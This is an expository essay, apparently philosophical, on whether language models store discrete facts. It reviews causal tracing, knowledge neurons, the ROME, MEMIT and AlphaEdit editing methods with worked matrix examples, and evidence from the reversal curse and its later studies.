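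Similar maps appeared in two larger models, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although early attention seemed more important in both. Changing the type of noise made little difference as long as it was strong enough. But integrated gradients, the technique Dai and colleagues had adapted to find knowledge neurons, gave scattered results on the same prompts and did not pick out the middle MLP layers. The two methods had also pointed to different places, since most of the knowledge neurons in BERT were in its top layers, at the blank where the answer goes. Researchers dispute whether either method measures storage.

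### The localized factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues used the traces to propose the localized factual association hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, when the model processes the subject's last token, each middle MLP layer receives a vector representing the subject and outputs properties of the subject that the model has memorized. These outputs add up over several layers, and attention in the higher layers then copies the result to the last position in the prompt.

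Meng and colleagues also conjectured that the order of the middle layers has no special importance, and that any one of them could store any fact. If so, no layer would be reserved for geography or sport, and the location of the Space Needle fact would depend partly on chance during training.

They also departed from the earlier view that a single neuron is the basic unit of memory. On their account, the key for a subject is the pattern of activation over all the neurons in the layer, and the second matrix converts the whole pattern into a value. Two subjects could activate many of the same neurons and still have different keys. A fact would then be a pattern paired with an output, and it would not need a neuron of its own.

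The hypothesis is about what Meng and colleagues call factual associations. They do not argue that GPT has beliefs in the philosophical sense, though they mention "other kinds of learned beliefs" when listing what they did not study, such as logical and numerical knowledge. A localist needs a further argument to show that a localized association is a belief.

### Newer models

Researchers have repeated the tracing experiments on more recent models and found mixed support for the hypothesis. Choe and colleagues tested 17 models. In the four they examined most closely, disabling the MLP layers where the effect was most concentrated reduced the indirect effect by 70 to 89 percent, compared with at most 31 percent for the corresponding attention layers. The gap appeared even in the Qwen and DeepSeek models, where other tests had shown a large role for early attention. Choe and colleagues think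 the disabling test underestimates attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran causal tracing on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two ordinary language models from 2024, and on LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion models of similar size. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, and each position can attend to the whole text. In all four models, they found an early site at the last token of the subject, where MLP layers contributed most.

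The diffusion results are evidence against attributing the original finding solely to GPT-2 XL's one-way attention. In that model, each position receives information only from earlier ones, so the subject's last token is the first position where the model has the complete name. LLaDA has no such restriction, and its developers trained it from scratch, yet recall occurred at the same site. Dream is less independent evidence because its training started from Qwen's weights. The effects in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out, however, even when Park and Jo compared facts that the paired models predicted with similar confidence.

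*Too Late to Recall* (2025) compares language models with models that also accept images. It reports that all the language models tested had an early site at the subject and a later one at the end of the prompt, with both attention and MLP layers involved at each. Gemma 3 12B and a Qwen2.5 model used both sites even when the subject was a picture. Several LLaVA-family models, which developers build by attaching an image processor to an existing language model, used only the later site for pictures. The study's hypothesis is that these models have trouble recalling facts about pictured subjects because they bypass the early MLP layers.

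Mixture-of-experts models contain parallel MLPs, called experts, so researchers can test whether recall depends on a single expert. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) found that one expert in layer 44 of a Qwen3 model contributed more to recall than comparable experts did. In Mixtral, no single expert stood out, and only the full set of experts that the model selected for the token accounted for the effect.

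Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) present the most serious difficulty for a simple localist view in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". To find which layers were needed at the subject's position, they replaced the vectors entering some layers with vectors for another person, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed those layers to process Merkel's name.

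Hochman and colleagues' results agree with the hypothesis about roughly where recall happens. On average, Llama needed no further processing of the subject after about layer 5, and Qwen3 needed none after about layer 8. But most facts required several layers, often not consecutive ones. In 79 percent of the Qwen3 cases, the necessary sequence skipped at least one layer. For more than 80 percent of facts in each model, they also found an alternative set of layers that could produce the same answer. They conclude that it is "simplistic and misleading" to think of facts as stored in specific MLP layers.

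The alternative routes may matter less than their number suggests, because Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the models use them in normal runs. Even if the models do, a localist could accept that a model stores a fact in several places, but could not easily maintain that it stores each fact in only one. All these models have publicly available weights, and most have fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the studies do not show how the largest commercial models recall facts.

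### A possible hidden code

A localist can still argue from these experiments that the pairings of keys and values in MLP layers may be the kind of hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues conceded would seriously undermine their argument. Recall involves several layers, but this does not rule out such a code, because discreteness does not depend on physical location.

Transformers also appear to differ from Network A in ways that matter to the 1990 argument. Network A used the same hidden units for every proposition, but researchers found small groups of neurons in BERT that affected particular facts and overlapped little with the groups for other kinds of facts. Many of the neurons that Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined also responded to recognizable patterns, unlike the hidden units of the networks the argument covers.

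So far, though, there is better evidence that these states and neurons help cause the model's answers than that each fact is stored separately. Causal tracing shows that states at the last token of "Space Needle" help to produce "Seattle". The same states may also carry the tower's height and architect, in which case restoring them would bring back all of it at once. When Dai and colleagues suppressed a fact's knowledge neurons, they measured the effect on that fact but not on other facts with the same relation, even though those facts shared some of the neurons. To show that the Space Needle's location is stored separately, a localist would have to edit the weights to change the tower's city and show that the model's other facts stay the same.

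## The case for separate storage: rewriting one fact in the weights

Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to argue that middle MLP layers store facts. But tracing changes only activations, so it could not show what the weights contain. To test their claim on the weights, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes one new association into one MLP layer. If the layer stores facts as they supposed, a single edit should make the model place the Space Needle in Paris without changing where it places other Seattle landmarks.

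### Treating a layer as a memory

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as an associative memory, a device that neural network researchers had studied since the 1970s. Such a memory holds pairs of vectors, each consisting of a key and a value. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the columns of a matrix V, then W is a good memory for these pairs when

WK ≈ V

Multiplying any of the keys by W gives roughly the matching value. The key is the layer's activation pattern at the subject's last token, and the value is the layer's output there. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key k* for the tower, a value v* that leads to "Paris", and a new matrix Ŵ that maps k* to v*.

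To get the key, Meng and colleagues ran the model on short random texts that ended with the subject's name. They recorded the neurons' activations in layer 18 at the last token and averaged them across the texts. The averaging helps because these activations also depend on the words before the name. When they used the name alone, ROME's overall score on their main test fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

ROME does not look for an existing value that stands for being in Paris. It constructs one by starting with a candidate vector, substituting it for the layer's output at the last subject token, and adjusting it for up to 20 steps until the model completes the prompt with "Paris". The weights stay fixed during this search. Each step tries to reduce the sum of two quantities:

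−log P(Paris) + λ × (change in the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a")

The first term shrinks as "Paris" becomes more probable. The second, weighted by λ, keeps the model from treating the tower as a different kind of thing, such as a university or a song.

The last step is to find Ŵ. It should return v* for k* exactly, and otherwise fit the existing pairs as well as possible:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

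Without the condition on k*, the best matrix W satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The condition adds one term, which contains an unknown vector Λ:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Since Ŵk* must equal v*, it follows that

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator of this fraction is the difference between the value the layer should return and the value it returns now. The row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ determines how much the edit affects any other key k, because the layer's output for k changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. If that number is zero, the output stays the same. A column multiplied by a row is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

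The formula no longer contains the old values V, so ROME can compute an edit without them. It still requires C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 activation vectors that the model produced while processing Wikipedia articles. An edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on the graphics card they used.

### A memory with two landmarks

A tiny memory shows what the formula does. Let the Space Needle have the key (1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower the key (1, 1). Let (1, 0) be the value for Seattle and (0, 1) the value for Paris. The following matrix, with each inner bracket as one row, stores both facts:

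W = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]

Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (1, 0), which is Seattle, and multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (0, 1), which is Paris. To move the Space Needle to Paris, set k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). The calculation then runs as follows:

C = KKᵀ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

C⁻¹k* = (1, −1)

Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), because (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 1

Ŵ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 1], [1, −1]] = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]

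The new matrix returns (0, 1), the vector for Paris, when given the Space Needle. It still returns (0, 1) for the Eiffel Tower.

The two keys overlap, since both begin with 1. C⁻¹ keeps this overlap from changing the Eiffel Tower's value by replacing the direction (1, 0) with (1, −1), which is at right angles to the Eiffel Tower's key. If the edit had used (1, 0), the Space Needle would still have moved to Paris, but the Eiffel Tower's value would have changed from (0, 1) to (−1, 2).

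This protection is perfect only because the memory holds just two landmarks. Suppose we add a third with the key (0, 1). The Eiffel Tower's key is now the sum of the other two keys, so its value must be the sum of their values. Changing the Space Needle's value therefore changes at least one of the others. ROME's formula changes both by equal amounts in opposite directions, and the Eiffel Tower's value becomes (−0.5, 1.5).

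Real layers are crowded in this way. A key in GPT-2 XL has several thousand numbers, but the layer has to respond sensibly to every token in every context, so there are far more keys than numbers in each key. Most directions that would separate the Space Needle from one landmark overlap with the key of something else. ROME can therefore only minimize the total interference, which it estimates from the sample of Wikipedia text, and researchers have to measure how much remains.

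### The CounterFact tests

To measure this, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each specify a false fact to edit into the model. They chose false facts because a model may already give a true correction some probability, which would make the edit look more successful than it is. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It contains the prompt to edit, two rewordings such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten prompts about other subjects whose headquarters are in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. The model's answers about these subjects should not change.

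They scored each edit by comparing the probabilities of two objects, here "Glasgow" and "Ankara":

- Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt.
- The paraphrase score is the same percentage for the reworded prompts.
- The neighbourhood score is the percentage of prompts about neighbouring subjects on which the true object is still more probable than the new one.

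They compared ROME with several other ways of changing a fact. Fine-tuning trains one layer further on the new statement, and constrained fine-tuning also limits how far each weight can move. MEND uses a second network that learns to predict suitable weight changes. Knowledge-neuron editing, which Dai and colleagues proposed, changes the output vectors of the few neurons that their method links to a fact. The results for GPT-2 XL, on 7,500 records, were:

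| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| Knowledge-neuron editing | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

ROME's edits lowered the neighbourhood score by only 2.7 points, from 78.1 to 75.4, so most of the gap below 100 was there before editing. The other methods either failed on many rewordings or changed many neighbouring facts. On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9 for efficacy and 99.1 for paraphrases, and the neighbourhood score fell from 83.0 to 78.9.

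These scores count an edit as successful whenever the new object is more probable than the old one, even by a small margin. The new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt, but by 62.7 points on the reworded prompts. The new fact carried over to other wordings, but less strongly than the paraphrase score of 96.4 suggests.

Knowledge-neuron editing raised efficacy only 6.5 points above the unedited model's. This is some evidence that a fact corresponds to a pattern over a whole layer rather than to a few neurons of its own. The evidence isn't strong, because Dai and colleagues developed their method for BERT, and Meng and colleagues ran another group's version of it with the default settings.

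### What edited models write

A model could pass these tests and still be inconsistent in longer text, so Meng and colleagues also examined what the edited models wrote. One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After ROME was used to make this edit, the model wrote that Curie worked with "a fellow physician" and, given a different prompt, that he invented the first vaccine. The edit did not change the model's description of Robert Millikan, another physicist, whom it wrongly called an astronomer both before and after. When MEND was used instead, the model gave Millikan a career in medicine too.

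In another comparison, Meng and colleagues tried to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome by editing either an MLP layer with ROME or the attention matrices of a later layer with constrained fine-tuning. Both edited models completed the original prompt with "Rome". But when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the model with edited attention still described it as a symbol of France, while the ROME-edited model described it as the symbol of Rome. Meng and colleagues take this to show that the MLP layers recall facts, whereas the later attention layers only help to choose the next word. However, the two edits also differed in method, and constrained fine-tuning generalized poorly when applied to an MLP layer too, so the method may partly explain the difference.

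Fifteen volunteers also compared passages about 50 false facts, generated by the unedited model, the ROME-edited model and a model edited by constrained fine-tuning. They made 150 judgements in all, and were 1.8 times more likely to prefer ROME over constrained fine-tuning for consistency with the new fact. They found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, which the automatic measure of fluency had not shown.

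### From one edit to thousands

ROME changes one fact at a time. If a model stores facts separately, it should also accept many new ones without losing the earlier ones, so the number of edits it can take is relevant to the localist view. Meng and colleagues introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). It writes many facts at once and divides the change over several layers. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J and takes about nine hours to make 10,000 edits.

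Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that ROME, MEMIT and a later method called AlphaEdit all come from one formula. With K₁ and V₁ for the new keys and values, each method chooses Ŵ to minimize

λ₁‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖ŴK − V‖²

The first term measures how badly the layer fits the new facts, and the second how badly it fits the old ones. ROME is the extreme case in which λ₁ grows without limit, so the new fact must fit exactly. MEMIT gives both terms a finite weight and accepts a compromise. With equal weights, its change to a layer is, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) sets out,

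Ŵ − W = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In the example with two landmarks, this would move the Space Needle only halfway to Paris, to (0.5, 0.5), because its old value still counts. In practice, researchers tune the weights so that the edit succeeds.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that MEMIT could handle about a hundred times as many edits as other approaches. It also tested whether different kinds of fact interfere with one another when MEMIT writes them together. For four mixtures of two relations, the score was close to the average of the two relations' separate scores. We would expect this if the facts were separate entries, though the result only covers newly written facts.

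*AlphaEdit* (2024) instead protects the old facts first. It takes a sample of existing keys and finds the directions in which they have almost no component, together called the null space. It allows changes only in those directions. In the example, if only the Eiffel Tower's key needs protection, (1, −1) is such a direction, and it is the one ROME used. If the third landmark's key needs protection as well, no direction remains. AlphaEdit also adds a penalty for disturbing the facts it wrote earlier.

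In theory, this kind of edit cannot affect the protected knowledge. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, tested this by writing 2,000 CounterFact edits into each of three models, in batches of 100. Efficacy was above 99 percent in all three, and the paraphrase scores were between 93 and 96 percent, close to the original results. But the neighbourhood score fell from 89 to 69 percent in Llama 3 8B, from 78 to 66 in GPT-2 XL and from 83 to 76 in GPT-J. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and CounterFact's neighbours evidently depend on other keys. The edited models also produced incoherent text despite their high scores. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused the incoherence.

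The method worked on Qwen2.5 3B but not on Phi-3 or Gemma 2, where efficacy stayed below 50 percent, no better than choosing at random between the old object and the new one. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that these two models arrange their layers in ways that break the method's assumptions.

### How many edits a model can take

The number of edits a method can sustain depends on whether it writes them together or one after another. Writing 2,000 facts in batches of 100 changes the weights only 20 times. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that repeated edits with ROME or MEMIT steadily damaged neighbouring facts, and that a single ROME edit sometimes disabled the model. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits one at a time and found that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000. When they wrote the same number of edits together, the model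 still worked.

They attribute the difference to the growth of the weights. If each edit ignores the previous ones, the size of the edited matrix can grow in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit takes account of the earlier keys, as AlphaEdit does, the size can grow only with the logarithm of that number. Liu and colleagues derived an update that gives the same matrix after every edit as writing all the edits so far in one batch, and they proved that this keeps the growth below a fixed limit. (The proof assumes that the keys and target values come from the original, unedited model.)

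With this update, Qwen3 8B gave 91.3 percent of the new CounterFact answers after 10,000 edits, and its general language skills stayed nearly the same. But it gave the new answer to only 49.0 percent of the reworded prompts and scored 8.8 percent on keeping its answers to other prompts. Both figures were already low after 1,000 edits, at 54.4 and 11.3 percent, so the number of edits was not the main cause. On zsRE, an easier set of question-and-answer pairs, the model gave the new answer to 84.5 percent of the reworded prompts.

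The longest sequences of edits come from methods that, unlike ROME, do not solve for a key and a value. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one called StableEdit, which computes how an MLP layer's output would have to change to make the new answer more likely, then rescales this change using running averages from all earlier edits. Llama 3 8B gave 25 percent of the new answers before editing and 72 percent after 500,000 edits, or 67 percent when the prompts were reworded. MEMIT had scored close to zero after about 20,000 edits, and AlphaEdit's results varied from zero to 86 percent, depending on the model and the dataset.

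StableEdit's long run of edits is not clearly evidence for separate storage. Accuracy on supposedly unrelated questions rose from 39 to 54 percent, so the edits affected other answers too, perhaps because the model learned the style of the expected answers. Ma and colleagues also found, for two earlier methods of this type, that later edits succeeded more often when the early ones had already been made, whereas changing one entry in a list does not normally make it easier to change another.

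Editing methods score lower on stricter tests. *EtCon* (2025) tests them under conditions closer to real use and reports averages between 44 and 57 percent for its own method, while most other methods score far lower. All these experiments used models with at most about 8 billion parameters. In such models, current methods can write thousands of facts, and in one case hundreds of thousands, but their paraphrase and neighbourhood scores are lower than those ROME achieved with one fact.

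### What an edit shows about storage

Localists point out that an experimenter can edit GPT-2 XL to place the Space Needle in Paris without changing where it places other landmarks. The model's facts therefore appear to pass the test of discreteness.

A successful ROME edit produces the kind of difference that Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not find between Networks A and B. The edited GPT-2 XL differs from the original only by the matrix Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, which corresponds to the new fact. This matrix also has a causal role, since subtracting it would restore the old answers. The new fact appears under rewordings and in free text, so the edit does more than attach "Paris" to one string of words, although it works only from the subject to the object.

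The neighbourhood test, however, compares different subjects, not different facts about one subject. The key k* stands for the Space Needle alone, so the layer returns the same v* whatever the prompt asks about the tower. That value must therefore carry everything the layer contributes about the tower, including any information about its height or architect, and ROME replaces all of it at once. The only protection is the term that preserves predictions after "Space Needle is a", and it is not always enough. After an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

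So the unit that ROME rewrites is closer to a record about a subject than to a single belief. Several edits about one subject have nearly the same key, and the layer can return only one value for that key, so the edits are hard to keep separate. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), which studies edits of this kind, reports that even its own method's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3 percent after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2 percent after 40. Forty edits is very few compared with the thousands that models accept when the subjects differ.

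The edits also do not establish sentence-like structure, in which the key would be the subject and the value a predicate such as "is in Paris". ROME computes a new value for each edit, and Meng and colleagues did not test whether the value computed for one tower would also make the model place another tower in Paris. Without such reuse, the value resembles a phrase memorized whole more than a predicate.

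A more basic difficulty is that ROME can write a fact into a layer without finding one there. It computes the update from the subject, the relation and the new object, and never uses the old object, "Seattle", or looks up how the model stored it. The derivation assumes that W is already a good memory for a set of pairs, but the formula does not depend on this. For any matrix, even a random one, the same update makes the layer return v* for k* while changing its outputs for the other keys as little as possible. Whether those changes are small depends on how much room the keys leave, not on whether the layer stored facts as separate items. A wide enough layer would accept the new entry even if everything it had learned in training were spread over all its weights.

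By analogy, suppose a receptionist knows the building well, and someone tapes a note to the desk saying that the dentist has moved to the fourth floor. The receptionist now sends visitors to the fourth floor however they ask for the dentist, and still gives the same directions to other offices. The note is a separate item, and removing it would restore the old answer. But the fact that a note changed the answer does not show that the receptionist's earlier answers came from notes.

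The tracing results suggest that ROME's entries may differ from the facts the model learned in training. In the tracing experiments, restoring one MLP layer's output had almost no effect, yet ROME could replace the answer by changing one layer's output. This is probably because the search for v* continues until the new vector outweighs the other layers' contributions. If so, the new fact depends on a single strong entry, whereas several layers supported the old one.

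Meng and colleagues had reason to think they had also found where the original facts were stored. Their edits generalized best at the last subject token in the middle layers, the location identified by tracing, though later work has questioned whether tracing predicts where edits work best. An edit succeeds only if the model produces a similar key for the Space Needle in many contexts and later layers use the inserted vector correctly for many prompts, and the formula cannot ensure either. The edits' success therefore indicates that information about a subject can enter the computation in the middle layers, and that later parts of the model treat it as information about that subject.

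A more direct test would be to remove the part of the original trained weights responsible for "Seattle", without replacing it, and check whether the model can still correctly give the tower's height, its architect and the locations of its neighbours.

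## The case that only word associations are stored

Someone who hears "salt" may think of "pepper". The link between the two words is neither true nor false, and we wouldn't normally call it a belief. On the associationist view, a language model's weights contain links of roughly this kind. Researchers can find and change the link from "Space Needle" to "Seattle", but on this view the link does not represent the proposition that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

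Propositions differ from associations in ways that experimenters can test. The proposition that dentists treat toothache stays the same if someone replaces "toothache" with "tooth pain". The proposition that Mary is Tom's mother is about both people, so anyone who has it should be able to use it starting from either one. An association can depend on a particular word, and it can lead from one word to another but not back.

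### Grammar in the same kind of neurons

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the methods for locating and editing facts to grammar. The use of "those horses" rather than "that horses" is a pattern in English, not a fact about horses. If the methods can also locate and edit this pattern, their success does not by itself show that they have found a stored fact.

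Niu and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of sentences that differed in one point of grammar, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and searched BERT with the scoring method that had picked out knowledge neurons. The search selected one neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and never for "this" or "that". It selected another for most combinations with "this" or "that", and never for the plural words. Both neurons were in the upper layers, where the knowledge neurons had been, and the effect was about as concentrated as it was for facts.

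Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words less likely, including "several" and "both", which were not used to find the neuron. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that usually goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. But the neuron may instead respond to the idea of there being more than one thing, since only several things can be scattered.

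Intervening on the neurons rarely changed which word the model ranked higher. In the most affected test, BERT still ranked the correct word higher in 94.8 percent of the sentences, down from 100 percent. Meng and colleagues had reported that causal tracing for facts shows an early site, where MLP layers matter, and a separate later site, where attention matters. When causal tracing was applied to grammar, this separation largely disappeared. Niu and colleagues add that many individual factual prompts don't show it either.

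These results remove one argument for the localist view, because they show that researchers can locate and edit things other than facts. They do not show that facts are stored as word patterns, since the same parts of a model can store both facts and word patterns.

### Symmetry and synonyms

The more direct evidence comes from two tests of ROME. For the symmetry test, Niu and colleagues used capitals, since each country normally has one capital and each capital belongs to one country. For example, they edited the model to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, then checked whether it gave "Canada" a higher probability than "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". They also tested the reverse, making Ottawa the capital of Italy and then asking for Italy's capital.

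For the synonym test, they changed a person's field of work and asked for the person's occupation. If Anaxagoras now works in linguistics instead of philosophy, the model should find "linguist" more probable than "philosopher". The edits almost always worked on the prompt used to make them, with success rates between 96 and 100 percent. The success rates on the related prompts were much lower:

| Test | Number of edits | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B |
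|---|---|---|---|
| Field of work, then occupation | 568 | 52.4% | 58.4% |
| City's country, then country's capital | 234 | 23.7% | 33.4% |
| Country's capital, then city's country | 703 | 25.2% | 33.6% |

Another edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist when the prompt mentioned "tooth pain" or "odontalgia". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which are often interpretable in linguistic terms but do not amount to knowledge.

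An edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada does not remove the information that Rome is the capital of Italy, which appeared in many of the model's training texts. To prefer "Canada" to "Italy" in the symmetry test, the model would have to infer that Rome cannot be the capital of both countries and give up the older fact. A low score may therefore show a failure to make that inference, and not only a failure to reverse the new fact.

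The synonym scores are ambiguous too. The unedited model presumably favoured "philosopher", so a score of 52 percent suggests that many edits also changed the occupation. An associationist can reply that "linguistics" and "linguist" are similar words, so a link to one would strengthen the link to the other. Someone who does not know the word "odontalgia" can believe that dentists treat toothache without believing that they treat odontalgia. But unfamiliarity would not explain a failure on "tooth pain", which any English speaker understands.

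### Why an edit works in one direction

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a ROME edit changes an association in only one direction. In their example, the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris does not work in reverse, because ROME computes the key from the subject's name alone and the object, "Paris", affects only the value. The prompt "The famous tower in Paris is the" does not contain the name "Space Needle", so the model never produces the edited key. At "Paris" the layer receives a different key, for which ROME changes the output as little as it can, so the model should continue much as before. Even if the edit did add the new value there, it would make "Paris" more likely rather than "Space Needle", because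 ROME chose the value for that purpose. To reverse the fact, an experimenter would have to make another edit, with a key computed from "Paris" and a value that makes "Space Needle" likely.

Informal tests, mostly on GPT-2, support this view. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model gave directions to the tower that went past the Colosseum. But it completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", and still named the Eiffel Tower when asked for the famous tower in Paris. In one case it wrote that the famous tower in Paris was the Eiffel Tower and then added, "It's in Rome."

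Edits also failed to carry over to descriptions and translations. After an edit that changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French, the model output French whenever the prompt contained his name, but Spanish for "the founder of Amazon". Editing where cheese comes from did not affect "fromage", the French word for it, although edits to one kind of cheese sometimes changed the probabilities for others. The tester tried only a few prompts and found that the results varied with the wording.

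These results are better evidence about ROME than about what the model learned in training. ROME writes only to the subject's key, so its edits would work in one direction even in a model that had learned every fact in both directions. Evidence about ordinary learning has to come from facts that models learned in training.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known evidence of this kind in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented celebrities, which it could not have seen in its earlier training. In one group of sentences the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each group contained 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways. A further group presented its facts in both orders,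 so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, then answered new questions about the celebrities:

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Berglund and colleagues checked for signs that models had partly learned the reverse fact by comparing the probabilities they gave to the right name and to a random name from the training set. They found no detectable difference. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and more training examples did not help.

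They also tested GPT-4 on real facts. It could name a parent of a well-known actor 79 percent of the time, but given the parent's name it could identify the child only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. Base versions of the Llama 1 models, which had no such training, showed the same imbalance.

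When the sentence "A is B" is in the prompt, models easily answer in the reverse direction. So they can handle the relation, and the difficulty is in what their weights store. Berglund and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits the key-value picture. Training on "A is B" adjusts the weights to predict B after A. This may add information about B to the representation of A, but nothing in that step trains the model to add information about A to the representation of B.

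### Later work on the cause

The models in these experiments are now outdated, but research on the cause has continued. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) found that ordinary transformers can learn reversal if they don't have to work with names. Wang and Sun gave each person or thing a single learned vector instead of a name made of tokens, then trained GPT-2-style models on facts in both directions about some entities and in only one direction about others.

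The models were good at supplying the missing directions. Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for a right answer in first place, ½ for second place, and so on. The results ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, depending on the number of layers and training entities. Even a model with one layer did well. The transformer architecture therefore does not restrict a model to one-way associations.

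Wang and Sun propose two reasons why models that read names do worse. One is inconsistency. A model forms its representation of Tom Cruise in the lower layers when his name is in the prompt, but in the upper layers when his name is the answer, and it may never learn to treat these as the same person. The other is entanglement, which they derive from the way training updates an MLP layer. Let a and b be the layer's outputs for two entities, α and β the activations that produce them, η the size of the training step, and L the model's error. One step then changes a by

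−η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

The first term moves a in the direction that reduces the error for a. The second moves a because of b, by an amount that depends on how much the two sets of activations overlap. With the keys from the two-landmark example, (1, 0) and (1, 1), both ‖α‖² and αᵀβ equal 1. If the two gradients are equally large, training on the Eiffel Tower would move the Space Needle's value as far as training on the Space Needle itself. ROME uses C⁻¹ to limit this interference, but ordinary training has no such correction. In experiments with a model that predicts vectors for concepts instead of words, reversal got worse as more entities shared a first or last name.

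Other researchers have reduced the reversal curse by changing the training task. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained BERT-Large and Gemma 3 4B on sentences with some words blanked out. On Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities, BERT then answered 86.4 percent of the reversed questions correctly and Gemma 45.0 percent. But both scored zero when the training never blanked out the entity that the reversed question asks for. The models evidently needed training at predicting A from B to answer the reversed questions, as an associationist would expect if the two directions are separate links that each require their own training.

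Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a single representation of the fact behind the two directions by comparing MLP activations just before a model answered the forward question with those just before it answered the reversed one. The two sets of activations were far apart. Given the difference between two sets, a simple classifier could not reliably tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from certain pairs of separate facts. They conclude that the models probably store two entries. But the two questions have different answers, so activations just before the answer might differ even if both answers depended on one stored fact. The tests also could not detect a nonlinear connection between the two directions.

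### Failing to retrieve and failing to represent

Current models still show the imbalance, but it is much smaller. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the article's text up to a missing name, to check whether it could reproduce the fact in its original context. The strongest models reproduced 95 to 98 percent of the facts. On the facts it reproduced, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 percent of questions in the article's order and 74 percent in the reverse order without reasoning first. When it could reason first, the gap shrank from about 9 points to 2.

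The rise from zero for GPT-3 to 74 percent for GPT-5 is not a reliable measure of progress, because GPT-3 was trained on each invented fact in only one order, while GPT-5's training text may contain a Wikipedia fact in both.

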